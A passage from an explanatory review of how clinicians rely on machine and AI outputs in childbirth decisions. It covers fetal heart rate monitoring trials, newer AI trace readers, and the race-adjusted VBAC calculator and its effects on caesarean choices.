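Midwives and obstetricians also use a machine's output every day when they watch a continuous trace of a baby's heart rate during labour. They may have only minutes to decide whether the trace justifies an operation.

Doctors plan some caesareans before labour starts. They perform others during labour, usually because it has stopped progressing or they fear the baby is short of oxygen. Contractions briefly reduce the flow of blood to the placenta, and most babies cope easily. For the few who don't, a quick birth can prevent brain damage or death.

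Failing to operate in time can kill or disable the baby. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016) reports that about 2 in 1,000 newborns have moderate or severe encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. When oxygen loss is the cause, about a quarter of those with the moderate form develop cerebral palsy, and almost all those with the severe form die or survive with multiple disabilities. Such injuries also lead to large legal claims. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021) reports that obstetric cases made up 9 percent of negligence claims against the English health service in 2019–20, but half of the £2.3 billion it paid out.

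An unnecessary caesarean usually does much less harm, but it is still major surgery, with risks of bleeding, infection and blood clots. The scar on the womb can tear in a later labour, and the placenta can grow into it in a later pregnancy. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse argue in the BMJ that caesarean rates are higher than is best for the health of mothers and infants. When they wrote, about a third of births in the United States and a quarter in England were by caesarean.

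Doctors get lopsided feedback on these decisions. They can see the injury if they wait too long, but when they operate and the baby is healthy, they seldom learn whether the operation was necessary.

### How the trace works and why readings vary

Cardiotocography (CTG) records the fetal heart rate alongside the mother's contractions, usually through two sensors on her abdomen. Staff look at the baseline heart rate, its variation from moment to moment, and any temporary rises or dips. A dip that coincides with a contraction is usually harmless, but one that comes more than 20 seconds later may mean the baby is short of oxygen.

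According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, a normal trace is good evidence that a baby is well, but most abnormal patterns do not reliably indicate danger. Oxygen loss makes a baby's blood more acidic, and doctors can measure that acidity in blood from the umbilical cord at birth. O’Sullivan and colleagues cite a finding that 60 percent of babies with worrying traces did not have acidic blood.

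Readings vary because people judge the patterns by eye. They may disagree about where a wandering baseline lies, or whether a shallow dip counts. Experts also contradict their own earlier readings, as Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a public collection of 552 recordings, of which experts classed 149 as normal, 115 as pathological and 275 as suspect. Only 44 of the babies had a cord-blood pH below 7.05, a common research definition of a bad outcome (lower pH means more acid).

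The monitor can also record the wrong signal, such as the mother's heartbeat. Latest Health News' *Radiofrequency (RF) Safety Considerations for Wireless Cardiotocography (CTG) Monitoring Systems (DSI/2026/012)* (2026) summarizes a warning from the British medical devices regulator that wireless monitors can lose signals, mix them up or display incorrect traces.

### Continuous monitoring and caesarean rates

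The main alternative to continuous CTG is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals, often with a handheld device. A Cochrane review pooled 13 trials, with more than 37,000 women, that compared the two methods. The table gives its results as reported in *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* and *Need for more evidence in the prevention and management of perinatal asphyxia*, except for the cerebral palsy figure, which comes from an earlier version of the review cited in *Reducing stillbirths*. A relative risk above 1 means the outcome was more common with continuous CTG.

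| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Death around the time of birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.74 | 0.97–3.11 |
| Caesarean | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |
| Vaginal birth with instruments | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 |

Continuous CTG halved the risk of seizures but had no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy, and caesareans were 63 percent more common. The evidence is of moderate quality for seizures and low quality for caesareans.

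Brocklehurst cites a more favorable result for deaths that researchers attributed to oxygen loss. There were 7 such deaths among about 9,400 births with continuous monitoring and 17 among about 9,200 without it. However, six of the ten extra deaths came from one trial of about 1,400 women, and total deaths differed little, with 40 in the monitored group and 45 in the other.

These trials can't establish that over-reliance on a machine caused the extra caesareans. The monitors produced a trace but no advice, and staff had to interpret it themselves, so an operation might reflect a misreading of the trace rather than too much trust in it. Continuous monitoring also gave staff warnings they would not otherwise have had, and some of the extra operations may have prevented harm.

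Caesareans could also become more common even if staff judged the trace perfectly. Nelson and colleagues point to litigation as well as monitoring, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may operate despite thinking the baby is probably fine. Wired monitors also make it harder for women to move around, which may slow labour and give staff another reason to operate. To demonstrate over-reliance, a study would have to show that staff operated more often than the accuracy of the trace and the consequences of each kind of mistake justified.

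### What an alarm is worth when danger is rare

An invented example shows how hard that is to judge. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labours involve dangerous oxygen loss. An alarm with 80 percent sensitivity sounds for 8 of those 10 babies. If its specificity is 90 percent, it also sounds falsely for 99 of the other 990. Suppose also that staff can't tell right alarms from wrong ones and operate after a fixed share of all alarms.

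| | Baby in danger | Baby not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labours | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Operations after 30% of alarms | 2.4 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Operations after 50% of alarms | 4.0 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| Increase | 1.6 | 19.8 | 21.4 |

If staff operate after 50 percent of alarms instead of 30 percent, they perform about 21 more operations, fewer than 2 of them for babies in danger. Whether that is too many depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, h the harm that an operation prevents when the baby is in danger, and c the harm of the operation itself. Operating is worthwhile when

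p × h > c.

Here p is 8/107, or about 7.5 percent, so operating is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than about 13 times the harm of a caesarean. If the prevented harm is 100 times as great, staff should operate after every alarm, and operating after only half of them is under-reliance. If it is only 10 times as great, they should never operate on the alarm alone. We can't tell from the caesarean rate which case applies.

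Staff would do much better if they could tell which alarms were right. One way to check is fetal blood sampling, which measures the acidity of a few drops of blood from the baby's scalp. With good enough checks, staff might perform the same 32 operations but reach 7 of the 8 babies in danger whose alarms sounded, instead of 2 or 3. The alarm also stays silent for 2 of the 10 babies in danger, so staff who took silence as an all-clear could make an error of omission.

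### The INFANT trial

The largest trial of computer-read CTG took place in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, analyzed data from about 46,000 women, all of whom had continuous CTG displayed on a computer screen. For half of them, chosen at random, software also interpreted the trace and showed a blue, yellow or red alert according to how serious the abnormality seemed, but it did not recommend any action.

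According to Brocklehurst, the software had matched expert obstetricians on recorded traces, and in labours that ended in stillbirth it would have prompted intervention more than six hours before staff acted.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome for the baby | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Caesarean | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Vaginal birth with instruments | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Caesarean or instruments, at least partly for fetal distress | 26.0% | 25.1% |
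| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| At least one red alert | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| Median time from last red alert to birth | 58 minutes | 58 minutes |

For women whose staff saw no alerts, the researchers later ran the software on the recorded traces to see when it would have given an alert. "Poor outcome" covers deaths, encephalopathy and certain admissions to intensive or special care.

The alerts did not make babies safer. The relative risk of a poor outcome was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which is compatible with a reduction of at most about 18 percent. Development at age two did not differ significantly either. The caesarean rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with alerts, but a rough confidence interval of −0.2 to 1.4 points includes no difference. This result doesn't conflict with the Cochrane review, because that review compared continuous CTG with intermittent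 listening, while both groups in INFANT had CTG.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Staff may have ignored the alerts, which fits the finding that the median time from the last red alert to birth was the same whether or not staff saw the alerts. But staff who saw them took more fetal blood samples, and the rate of yellow alerts was 13 percent lower in their group. Brocklehurst and colleagues have no direct evidence for the cause, but suggest that these staff may have prevented further abnormalities, for example by giving less of a drug that strengthens contractions.

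Staff were also right to ignore many of the red alerts, and operating on every one would have been over-reliance. When an expert checked 473 readable traces, only 58 percent of the final red alerts reflected a valid concern about the baby. In another 27 percent, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat.

A better-supported explanation is that staff had usually noticed the problem already. A panel reviewed the care of 71 babies who had an adverse outcome and acidic cord blood, and judged that poor care had probably or possibly contributed in 14 of the 35 cases with alerts and 13 of the 36 without. Most of the preventable failures seemed to concern what staff did after they recognized the abnormality, and an alert that recommends no action can't help much with that. The panel's evidence is limited because the reviewers worked from case notes and knew that the babies had fared badly.

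Older evidence suggested that the problem was slow recognition. Brocklehurst describes a study of 38 severely asphyxiated babies in which staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognize severe abnormalities in the fetal heart rate. Staff in INFANT may have recognized abnormalities faster, or the two studies' reviewers may have judged recognition differently.

The two groups in INFANT also shared staff, who may have learned from the software and used that knowledge when caring for women without alerts. The trial's full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour*, describes this as unlikely to have had a significant effect. To hide a substantial benefit, this learning would have had to improve readings without alerts almost as much as the alerts improved readings with them.

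The fetal heart rate may contain too little information. Dagustun's *infant study day report* describes a presentation of the results that raised this possibility and asked whether the real problem was people's belief in the power of continuous monitoring. If so, everyone relies too much on the trace, with or without software, and a trial that gave both groups CTG could not detect this.

The trial offers only weak evidence of over-reliance on the software. Operations at least partly for fetal distress were 4 percent more common with alerts, or about nine more per 1,000 births. The difference was borderline by the trial's strict statistical standard for secondary outcomes. If it was real, the extra operations brought no visible benefit to babies. But the published results don't show how many operations followed wrong alerts, and the average could combine needless operations after false alarms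 with missed operations when the software gave no alert.

Two other trials of computer-read CTG measured how often women had operations. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that a system called Omniview-SisPorto, tested with 7,320 women, did not significantly change the rate of obstetric interventions or of acidic cord blood. A trial of another system, with only 720 women, reported fewer caesareans and better outcomes for babies. The result needs confirming in a larger trial, but it shows that computer readings need not lead to more operations. If software reassures staff about harmless patterns, relying on it could prevent caesareans.

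### Newer AI readers

Recent AI has not yet made the trace a reliable guide. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, reports that AI readers of CTG typically have an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a reader assigns a higher risk to a random affected baby than to a random unaffected one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

AI systems can also perform much worse on new patients than on the data used to develop them. *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Miyata, Shibata and colleagues, 2025) compared two such systems with Japanese obstetricians and midwives on 489 traces, 31 of them from babies with signs of asphyxia. The clinicians' AUC was 0.69, while the AI systems, which had done much better on their development data, scored 0.51 and 0.52. The better system and the clinicians each found 7 of the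 31 affected babies, but the system raised 83 false alarms and the clinicians 37. Someone who trusted this software because of its earlier results would have relied on it far too much.

A larger study found a benefit from AI assistance. In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (2026), Ben M'Barek and colleagues asked 211 clinicians from 23 countries to predict whether babies would have a cord-blood pH below 7.15. For a random two thirds of each clinician's cases, a simple statistical model gave a risk estimate and showed which features of the trace had raised or lowered it. Clinicians were right in 61.4 percent of cases with this help and 54.0 percent without it. They identified 61.7 percent of the affected babies with help, compared with 49.3 percent without it, and specificity did not change significantly.

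The published figures also allow a rough check on reliance. Clinicians disagreed with the model in 31.6 percent of cases with assistance and 41.0 percent without. The article swaps these two figures, but only the order given here fits its overall rate of 34.6 percent. Combining these disagreement rates with the published accuracy figures gives the following estimates.

| | Model's output hidden | Model's output shown |
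|---|---|---|
| Clinicians matched the model when it was right | 59% | 71% |
| Clinicians matched the model when it was wrong | 58% | 62% |
| Clinicians' accuracy | 54% | 61% |
| Model's accuracy | about 70% | about 72% |

Seeing the output increased clinicians' agreement with the model's right predictions much more than with its wrong ones. The 62 percent in the second row does not show severe over-reliance, because clinicians made the same mistakes almost as often when they could not see the output. Overall they under-relied on the model, since always following it would have made them right in about 72 percent of cases. They learned the true outcome after each case, so they had some chance to discover how accurate the model was.

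The figures might be different on a labour ward. Half of the babies in the study had a pH below 7.15, compared with about 12 percent of those with a recorded pH in INFANT. At INFANT's rate, if the assisted clinicians' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about one in six of their warnings would be correct. Ben M’Barek and colleagues also tested the model on a database already used to validate it, and they excluded all caesarean births. They suggest that AI could improve detection without increasing unnecessary interventions, but nobody in the study decided whether to operate.

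Some software describes the trace without predicting an outcome. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the manufacturer GE HealthCare, compared an algorithm's labels with those of nurses on 800 traces. The algorithm was "non-inferior" on every measure except the duration of contractions, meaning that the experts who judged the labels probably accepted the algorithm's at most 15 percentage points less often than the nurses'. That margin allows for important errors. The algorithm detected 74 percent of traces with dips in the heart rate, compared with 91 percent for the nurses, so a midwife who relied on it instead of looking for dips herself would miss more of them.

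None of these newer studies measured caesareans. Other developers are looking for better signals than the heart rate alone. Dartmouth (2026) describes a federally funded project to build a wearable system that uses AI and several sensors to monitor mother and baby. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, also plans to combine new signals into a single result for clinicians (Health Data Management, *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027*, 2026). A single result would be easier to use but could make it harder for staff to notice when one of the signals is wrong.

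### What staff and mothers say about deferring to the monitor

Obstetricians and midwives say they would not simply defer to AI. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a proposed system that would combine CTG with other clinical information. The clinicians wanted evidence that it was accurate and improved outcomes, and many said that final responsibility should stay with them. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'"

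That remark suggests that legal responsibility could make staff distrust the software's reassurance, because they would be blamed if it proved wrong, but act on its warnings, because ignoring one would be hard to defend. Another obstetrician said of risk, "I don't want low risk, I want none." A doctor with that attitude could operate after a false alarm without having much trust in the alarm.

None of the 13 clinicians interviewed had used the system. Dlugatch and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether staff would still see themselves as the authority once they had such a tool. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also said that the warning alone was not enough reason to do so. Interviews can show what clinicians value and fear, but not how often they would accept a wrong reading on a busy night shift.

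In *Tending to the machine*, Fox, Coddington and colleagues (2024) analyzed written comments from a survey of 861 women who had given birth in Australia. Many said that staff paid more attention to the fetal monitor than to them, and the researchers named one group of comments "Over reliance on an unreliable machine".

In one comment, a woman said that a midwife doubted she was having contractions because the machine showed none, until another midwife felt them by hand. If her account is right, the first midwife let the machine replace a simple check, which is automation bias. Another woman wrote that her baby was deprived of oxygen for a long time and needed four minutes of resuscitation, although the trace had shown nothing unusual. Her case shows that a trace can miss danger, but not that staff relied on it too much, because they may have had no other sign that anything was wrong.

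The survey can't show how common such events are, because Fox and colleagues recruited women through social media and chose not to count how many made each kind of comment. They also state that they share a midwifery philosophy that supports the natural process of birth, which may have influenced how they grouped the comments. The women could reliably report whether anyone looked at them, spoke to them or felt for a contraction, but they could not see how much the trace influenced a doctor's decision. Often neither they nor the doctor could know whether a caesarean had been necessary.

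## Predicted chances of vaginal birth and the choice of caesarean

A woman who has already had a caesarean usually decides before labour begins whether to schedule another or have a trial of labour after caesarean, which ends in either a vaginal birth or an unplanned caesarean. Complications are least common after a vaginal birth, and an unplanned caesarean is riskier than a planned one. The decision therefore depends heavily on her chance of giving birth vaginally, which software can estimate.

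Most attempts at vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) succeed. In *Predicting VBAC Outcomes from U.S. Natality Data* (Anand, 2025), 73.6 percent of 643,029 attempts from 2017 to 2023 ended in a vaginal birth. But few American women who have had a caesarean attempt a vaginal birth. In 2018, only 13.3 percent of US births after a caesarean were vaginal (Kissel and Roy, 2025, *Understanding Variation in Cesarean Section Use*).

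### The VBAC calculator and its adjustment for race

In 2007 a network of US research hospitals, the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, published a formula that became known as the VBAC (vaginal birth after caesarean) calculator. A doctor entered the woman's age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for her previous caesarean, and her race and ethnicity, and got her predicted chance of a vaginal birth as a percentage. The network had fitted the formula to the records of 7,660 women. Its AUC was about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5.

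In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 17 clinicians and 31 patients and recordings of 14 prenatal visits to study how people used the calculator in 2019 and 2020. They report that Black and Hispanic women got scores 5 to 15 percentage points lower on average than white women with the same clinical history.

One patient, whom the researchers call Beatriz, had a Hispanic mother and a white father. Her score was 56 percent if her doctor entered her as white and 40 percent if Hispanic. Entering her as Hispanic roughly halved her predicted odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), from 1.27 to 0.67. The same proportional change in odds would lower a score of 95 percent to 91 and a score of 70 percent to 55. Women in the middle of the range lost the most points, and some hospitals set their cutoff there.

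One site in the study had a policy of performing a caesarean on any woman who scored below 63 percent. If the ethnicity entry affected everyone's odds as it did Beatriz's, a Hispanic woman would need a clinical history that would have given a white woman 76 percent to reach 63 percent.

A strict cutoff also takes the doctor's judgment out of the decision. In the terms of the judge-advisor experiments, it gives the score a weight of 1 and the doctor's own estimate a weight of 0, whatever the doctor thinks of algorithms. Over-reliance can therefore come from a hospital's rules as well as from an individual's trust.

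Some doctors made exceptions. One supported a Black patient with a score of 12 percent despite a colleague's doubts, and she gave birth vaginally. Her success doesn't prove the score wrong, since about one in eight women with that score should succeed, but a strict cutoff would have ruled out her attempt. Another Black patient, with a score of 25 percent, asked about vaginal birth and was told that her doctor would schedule a caesarean. She had to press for reasons before the doctor explained that her weight, age and race had lowered her chances, and a patient who doesn't know a score exists can't judge how much to rely on it.

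The cutoffs had some basis in evidence. Among women with scores below 60 percent, those who attempted labour had complications at twice the rate of those who scheduled a caesarean. But Rubashkin and colleagues point out that the absolute risks are small and that the decision depends on what each woman values. Even a perfectly accurate score isn't enough to decide whether she should attempt labour. Sebastian Ramos, an obstetrician writing in The Hospitalist, notes that the calculator's developers intended it only as an aid to counselling.

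The study was too small to show how many women lost the chance to attempt labour, and most of its data came from two sites without cutoffs. Rubashkin and colleagues also cite a national survey of midwives in which 40 percent said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21 percent reported that cutoffs were used to prohibit or discourage vaginal birth.

Public criticism began in 2019, according to Consumer Reports, when a Harvard medical student co-wrote a paper opposing the use of race in the calculator. In 2021 the network published a version that omits race and ethnicity and has about the same AUC as the old one. *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* found that the 2007 version had underestimated the chances of Black and Hispanic patients at one urban hospital.

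Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found no change in national rates of trial of labour or VBAC after the revision, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. If the adjustment had kept large numbers of Black and Hispanic women from attempting labour, their rates should have risen. However, hospitals with strict cutoffs may be too few to affect a national figure. Some clinicians had also stopped entering race before the revision, and others may have kept using the old version afterwards.

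### How a score changes recommendations

Hikade and colleagues tested the effect of removing race from the calculator, but not how much the calculator as a whole affects decisions. Jeffries, Falcone-Wharton and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring that in *Examining the Impact of the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Risk Calculator Estimation*. They asked 85 US maternity clinicians, mostly doctors, how they would counsel five hypothetical women. The clinicians later answered the same questions about five percentages, without knowing that these were the calculator's scores for the same women.

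| Calculator's score | Would recommend labour, from the case | Would recommend labour, from the score alone | Would agree to labour if asked, from the case | Would agree if asked, from the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 41.7% | 3.6% | 84.7% | 53.6% |
| 38.2% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| 56.9% | 84.7% | 66.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| 77.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 96.6% | 89.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

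At the lower scores, far fewer clinicians recommended labour when they saw only the score than when they saw only the case. The experiment shows roughly how far clinicians' recommendations could move if the score completely replaced their own estimate. It doesn't measure how much weight they give the calculator, because nobody saw a case and its score together.

For every case but the last, at least two thirds of the clinicians guessed a higher chance of success than the calculator gave. Jeffries and colleagues call the clinicians overly optimistic, but the women were invented, so the guesses could only be compared with the calculator's scores. The race adjustment in those scores, which the network later dropped, could account for some of the gap.

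A low estimate doesn't always change what a doctor offers. Newman, Feinberg and Kaimal (2012) surveyed 125 clinicians for *Clinician Accuracy in Predicting Successful Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. More than 90 percent of the clinicians would offer labour to a woman with one previous caesarean whatever chance of success they predicted, and their predictions mostly disagreed with the calculator's.

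### A Dutch decision aid that showed women their chances

Evidence from real births is limited. *The effect of the use of a decision aid* (Vankan, Schoorel and colleagues, 2019) compared six Dutch hospitals that introduced an aid for women with a previous caesarean to six similar hospitals that did not. The aid explained the risks and benefits of each kind of birth. At about 36 weeks, the doctor or midwife also used a formula to show the woman her chance of a vaginal birth, with no cutoff.

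Only 269 of the 483 women in the first group of hospitals received the aid. The table lists them separately from the other 214, whose figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Received the aid | Same hospitals, no aid | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned caesarean | 41.6% | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| Unplanned caesarean | 10.0% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Vaginal birth | 48.3% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
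| Vaginal birth among those who attempted labour | 83% | 70% | 67% |

Women who received the aid planned more caesareans, but this may be due to the hospitals or the training their staff received, because women in the same hospitals who never received the aid planned a caesarean just as often. Among women who attempted labour, those who received the aid gave birth vaginally more often than those who did not, although their predicted chances were similar. The aid may have helped by changing which women chose labour without changing how many did. This is only a plausible reading, because the researchers did not randomly assign the hospitals or the women.

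### Newer models

*Enhancing Obstetric Decision-Making With AI* (Abdelgadir Elhabeeb, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 studies of models that predict how a woman will give birth. Some predict vaginal birth after caesarean, and others predict an emergency caesarean or whether an induction of labour will succeed. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

Part of that range comes from when the prediction is made. An Israeli model that used information from 94,480 labours, including measurements taken as labour progressed, reached 0.82 to 0.93. Such a prediction can guide staff during labour, but it comes too late for a woman deciding whether to schedule a caesarean. Models that use information available before labour improve less on the original calculator. In a Danish study, they scored 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the calculator's method. On US birth records, Anand's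 neural network reached 0.73, and logistic regression, the method behind the 2007 calculator, reached 0.71.

Swedish models correctly identified more than 91 percent of the women who had vaginal births but fewer than 22 percent of those who had another caesarean. Most of the women who had another caesarean had a predicted chance of vaginal birth above 60 percent, so a 60 percent cutoff would not have spared them an unsuccessful labour.

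Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues judged 11 of the 17 studies to be at high risk of bias, often because nobody had tested the model on patients from elsewhere. Their ratings may be too lenient, since they rated one model, with an AUC of 0.89, as having a low risk of bias even though they list it as based on 40 women. They also found that few studies had examined how clinicians would use a model or whether it improved outcomes.

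One of the reviewed models, from the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai, updates its prediction during labour and had an AUC of 0.82 four hours after admission. Cedars-Sinai's *Machine-Learning Model Predicts Birth Method* (2023) explains that if a woman's chance of vaginal birth drops from 80 to 60 percent, staff can click on the number to see the reason, such as a new fever. Melissa Wong, who led the research, says the tool could prevent a caesarean when vaginal birth is likely, or a long labour when a caesarean is probable.

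### Learning from past decisions to operate

These models learn from how women gave birth, and a caesarean happens only when a doctor decides to operate. Kissel and Roy report that US hospitals' caesarean rates range from 7 to 70 percent. They studied unplanned caesareans in low-risk first births and compared hospitals above and below the median rate. Differences between hospitals, such as protocols and staffing, explained about 65 percent of the gap between the two groups, doctors' individual styles explained 29 percent, and patients' health explained the remaining 6 percent.

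Suppose two hospitals treat identical women with a previous caesarean. When labour stalls, doctors at the first hospital operate after two hours, while doctors at the second wait for four, so 60 percent of attempts end in vaginal birth at the first and 75 percent at the second. A model trained at each hospital would correctly predict its rate, and both models might rank women equally well. But if women needed a predicted chance of at least 63 percent to qualify for labour, a typical woman would qualify at the second hospital and not at the first. Her score would be lower at the first hospital because its doctors operate sooner, although she and her doctor would probably take it as a fact about her body.

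The race adjustment may have worked in the same way. Black women's attempts at labour still succeed less often than white women's (67.0 against 77.2 percent in the data of Hikade and colleagues), so race can help a formula predict the outcome. These figures don't measure how much of the gap comes from the way staff treat the women. A calculator that leaves out race can also still reflect past treatment. Rubashkin and colleagues note that the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, though Black and Hispanic women may have had more unnecessary ones.

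The Cedars-Sinai team seems to have dealt with part of this problem by training its model on 9,385 births attended by doctors and midwives with caesarean rates below 23.9 percent. The model's predictions should then reflect the habits of people who operate less often, but we can't tell from a model of past births whether those habits are the best ones.

### Low predictions that confirm themselves

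A low prediction can also help cause the caesarean it predicts. If a woman schedules surgery because of her score, nobody learns whether she would have given birth vaginally, so neither her doctor nor the calculator's developers can discover from her case that the score was too low.

A prediction can appear accurate because it changes how staff manage labour. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with a score of 40 percent, 55 would give birth vaginally if staff waited as long as usual. But staff expect most of the women to need a caesarean, so they operate early on 15 of those 55. The other 40 give birth vaginally, which matches the score.

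The little direct evidence doesn't establish that a low predicted chance of vaginal birth leads women to choose a caesarean. *MFMU TOLAC Calculator* (2022) compared women at one hospital who attempted labour, 79 with a score that staff knew and 125 without one. It reports that 78.5 percent of the women with a score and 70.9 percent of those without one had a vaginal birth. These figures are probably swapped, since no whole number of women makes up 70.9 percent of 125, while 56 of 79 is 70.9 percent. Either way, the difference could easily be due to chance. Women with a score also had a higher body mass index and were less likely to have had a previous VBAC. Above all, the comparison leaves out anyone whose low score led her to schedule a caesarean.

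The opposite result followed the introduction of a related calculator. Hamm, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal Morbidity and Birth Satisfaction After Implementation of a Validated Calculator*, studied women at a Philadelphia hospital before and after it began calculating each woman's risk of caesarean at the start of an induced labour. Staff put the risk on a board visible to doctors and nurses. The study excluded women with a previous caesarean.

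| Predicted risk of caesarean | Caesarean rate before | Caesarean rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| 20–39.9% | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| 40–59.9% | 51.7% | 33.0% |
| 60% or more | 61.1% | 52.6% |
| All women | 28.9% | 20.3% |

Caesareans became less common or stayed about the same in the lower rows, where they should have become more common if high predictions had encouraged staff to operate. Before the change, the caesarean rate in every group was within the predicted range. Afterwards, the rates in the three higher-risk groups were below their ranges, so the predictions had become too pessimistic. Staff who knew the risks may have managed labour more carefully. But the study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, and wound problems also fell from 4.7 to 1.3 percent, so other aspects of care may have changed too.

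### How extra weight on the algorithm could change a recommendation

An invented case shows how algorithm appreciation could affect the choice. A doctor thinks a woman has a 70 percent chance of a vaginal birth, but the calculator gives 42 percent. The doctor supports a trial of labour if the chance is above 60 percent. The table uses the average weights that participants in the photograph experiment gave to identical advice when it was labelled as coming from people or from an algorithm.

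| Weight on the calculator's score | Doctor's final estimate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 − 0.30 × 28 = 61.6% | Trial of labour |
| 0.45 | 70 − 0.45 × 28 = 57.4% | Planned caesarean |

The recommendation changes at a weight of about 0.36. With this score and threshold, the difference between the two weights affects the recommendation only for doctors whose own first estimates are between about 68 and 75 percent. Doctors with lower estimates would recommend a caesarean at either weight, and those with higher estimates would support labour.

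Whether the flip is a mistake depends on how accurate the doctor and the calculator are. If they are equally accurate, the best weight for the calculator is 0.50 and the best estimate is 56 percent, so the extra weight leads to the recommendation that fits the doctor's own threshold. If their errors are independent and the calculator's are typically twice as large as the doctor's, the best weight is 0.20 and the best estimate is 64.4 percent. In that case, over-reliance caused the flip.

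A bias in the score can matter more than the weight the doctor gives it. Suppose the woman is Hispanic and the 42 percent comes from the 2007 calculator. Removing an ethnicity adjustment as large as Beatriz's would raise the score to about 58 percent. Even at a weight of 0.45, the doctor's estimate would then be 64.6 percent, and the recommendation would be a trial of labour.

The weights come from lay people, and obstetricians may not give a calculator any extra weight. In the chest X-ray experiment, doctors made about the same decisions whether they thought the advice came from AI or from a radiologist.

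### Decisions without a calculator

Doctors' unaided judgment has its own biases, which good advice might correct. In 2021, the health economist Manasvini Singh published a study of 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two US hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, complications in one patient's delivery made the physician more likely to switch to the other delivery method for the next patient. After a caesarean with complications, the chance of a vaginal delivery rose by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. After a vaginal delivery with complications, the chance of a caesarean rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

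*Effect of background case characteristics on decisions in the delivery room* (2010) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers sent hypothetical cases to 1,247 obstetricians and varied the cases that came before a borderline one. Among those who responded, 75.4 percent chose a caesarean when the preceding cases were uncomplicated and 52.2 percent when they were abnormal, apparently because the borderline case seemed more serious in contrast to easy ones. This effect was much larger than the one Singh found, perhaps because the hypothetical case could reasonably go either way, while many real deliveries leave little room for choice.

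In both studies, a patient's treatment depended partly on other patients' cases. Singh's physicians seem to have reacted to a bad outcome by avoiding the delivery method that preceded it, whereas the obstetricians in the experiment judged one case by comparing it with others.

A calculator's score does not depend on the doctor's previous patient, so a doctor who consults it might be less influenced by that patient. But an error in the formula affects every woman with the same inputs in the same direction, while the reactions that Singh measured sometimes favour surgery and sometimes vaginal birth. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of error, or tested whether a score reduces the influence of earlier patients.

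### No direct test of AI advice about caesareans

No published experiment seems to have measured whether obstetricians or pregnant women over-rely on AI advice about caesareans, or whether they give it more weight than the same advice from a person. The idea that algorithm appreciation distorts this choice is an inference from laboratory results on other tasks and evidence that some hospitals turned scores into rules.

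A randomized trial in Taiwan may show whether such a tool changes women's choices. The protocol, *An innovative web-based decision-aid about birth after cesarean for shared decision making*, describes an aid that includes an AI estimate of the chance of VBAC. According to Veeva's *An interactive web based birth decision aid for shared decision making*, the researchers planned to enroll 172 women, give half the aid, and record their preferences and how they gave birth. The aid also contains videos, information about risks and exercises for weighing the options, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the AI estimate.

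The closest registered test of doctors' reliance on AI advice concerns premature birth. Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, describes a Danish experiment (NCT07402668) that aims to recruit 125 doctors in obstetrics and gynecology. They assess written cases with ultrasound images before and after seeing an AI prediction, shown as either "preterm" or "term", or as a percentage risk. The researchers will count helpful and harmful changes in the doctors' assessments, which could reveal over-reliance on wrong predictions. Because all the advice comes from an AI, the experiment can't show whether the doctors would have given a colleague's advice less weight. The researchers planned to finish collecting data in June 2026, but no results seem to have appeared.

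## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

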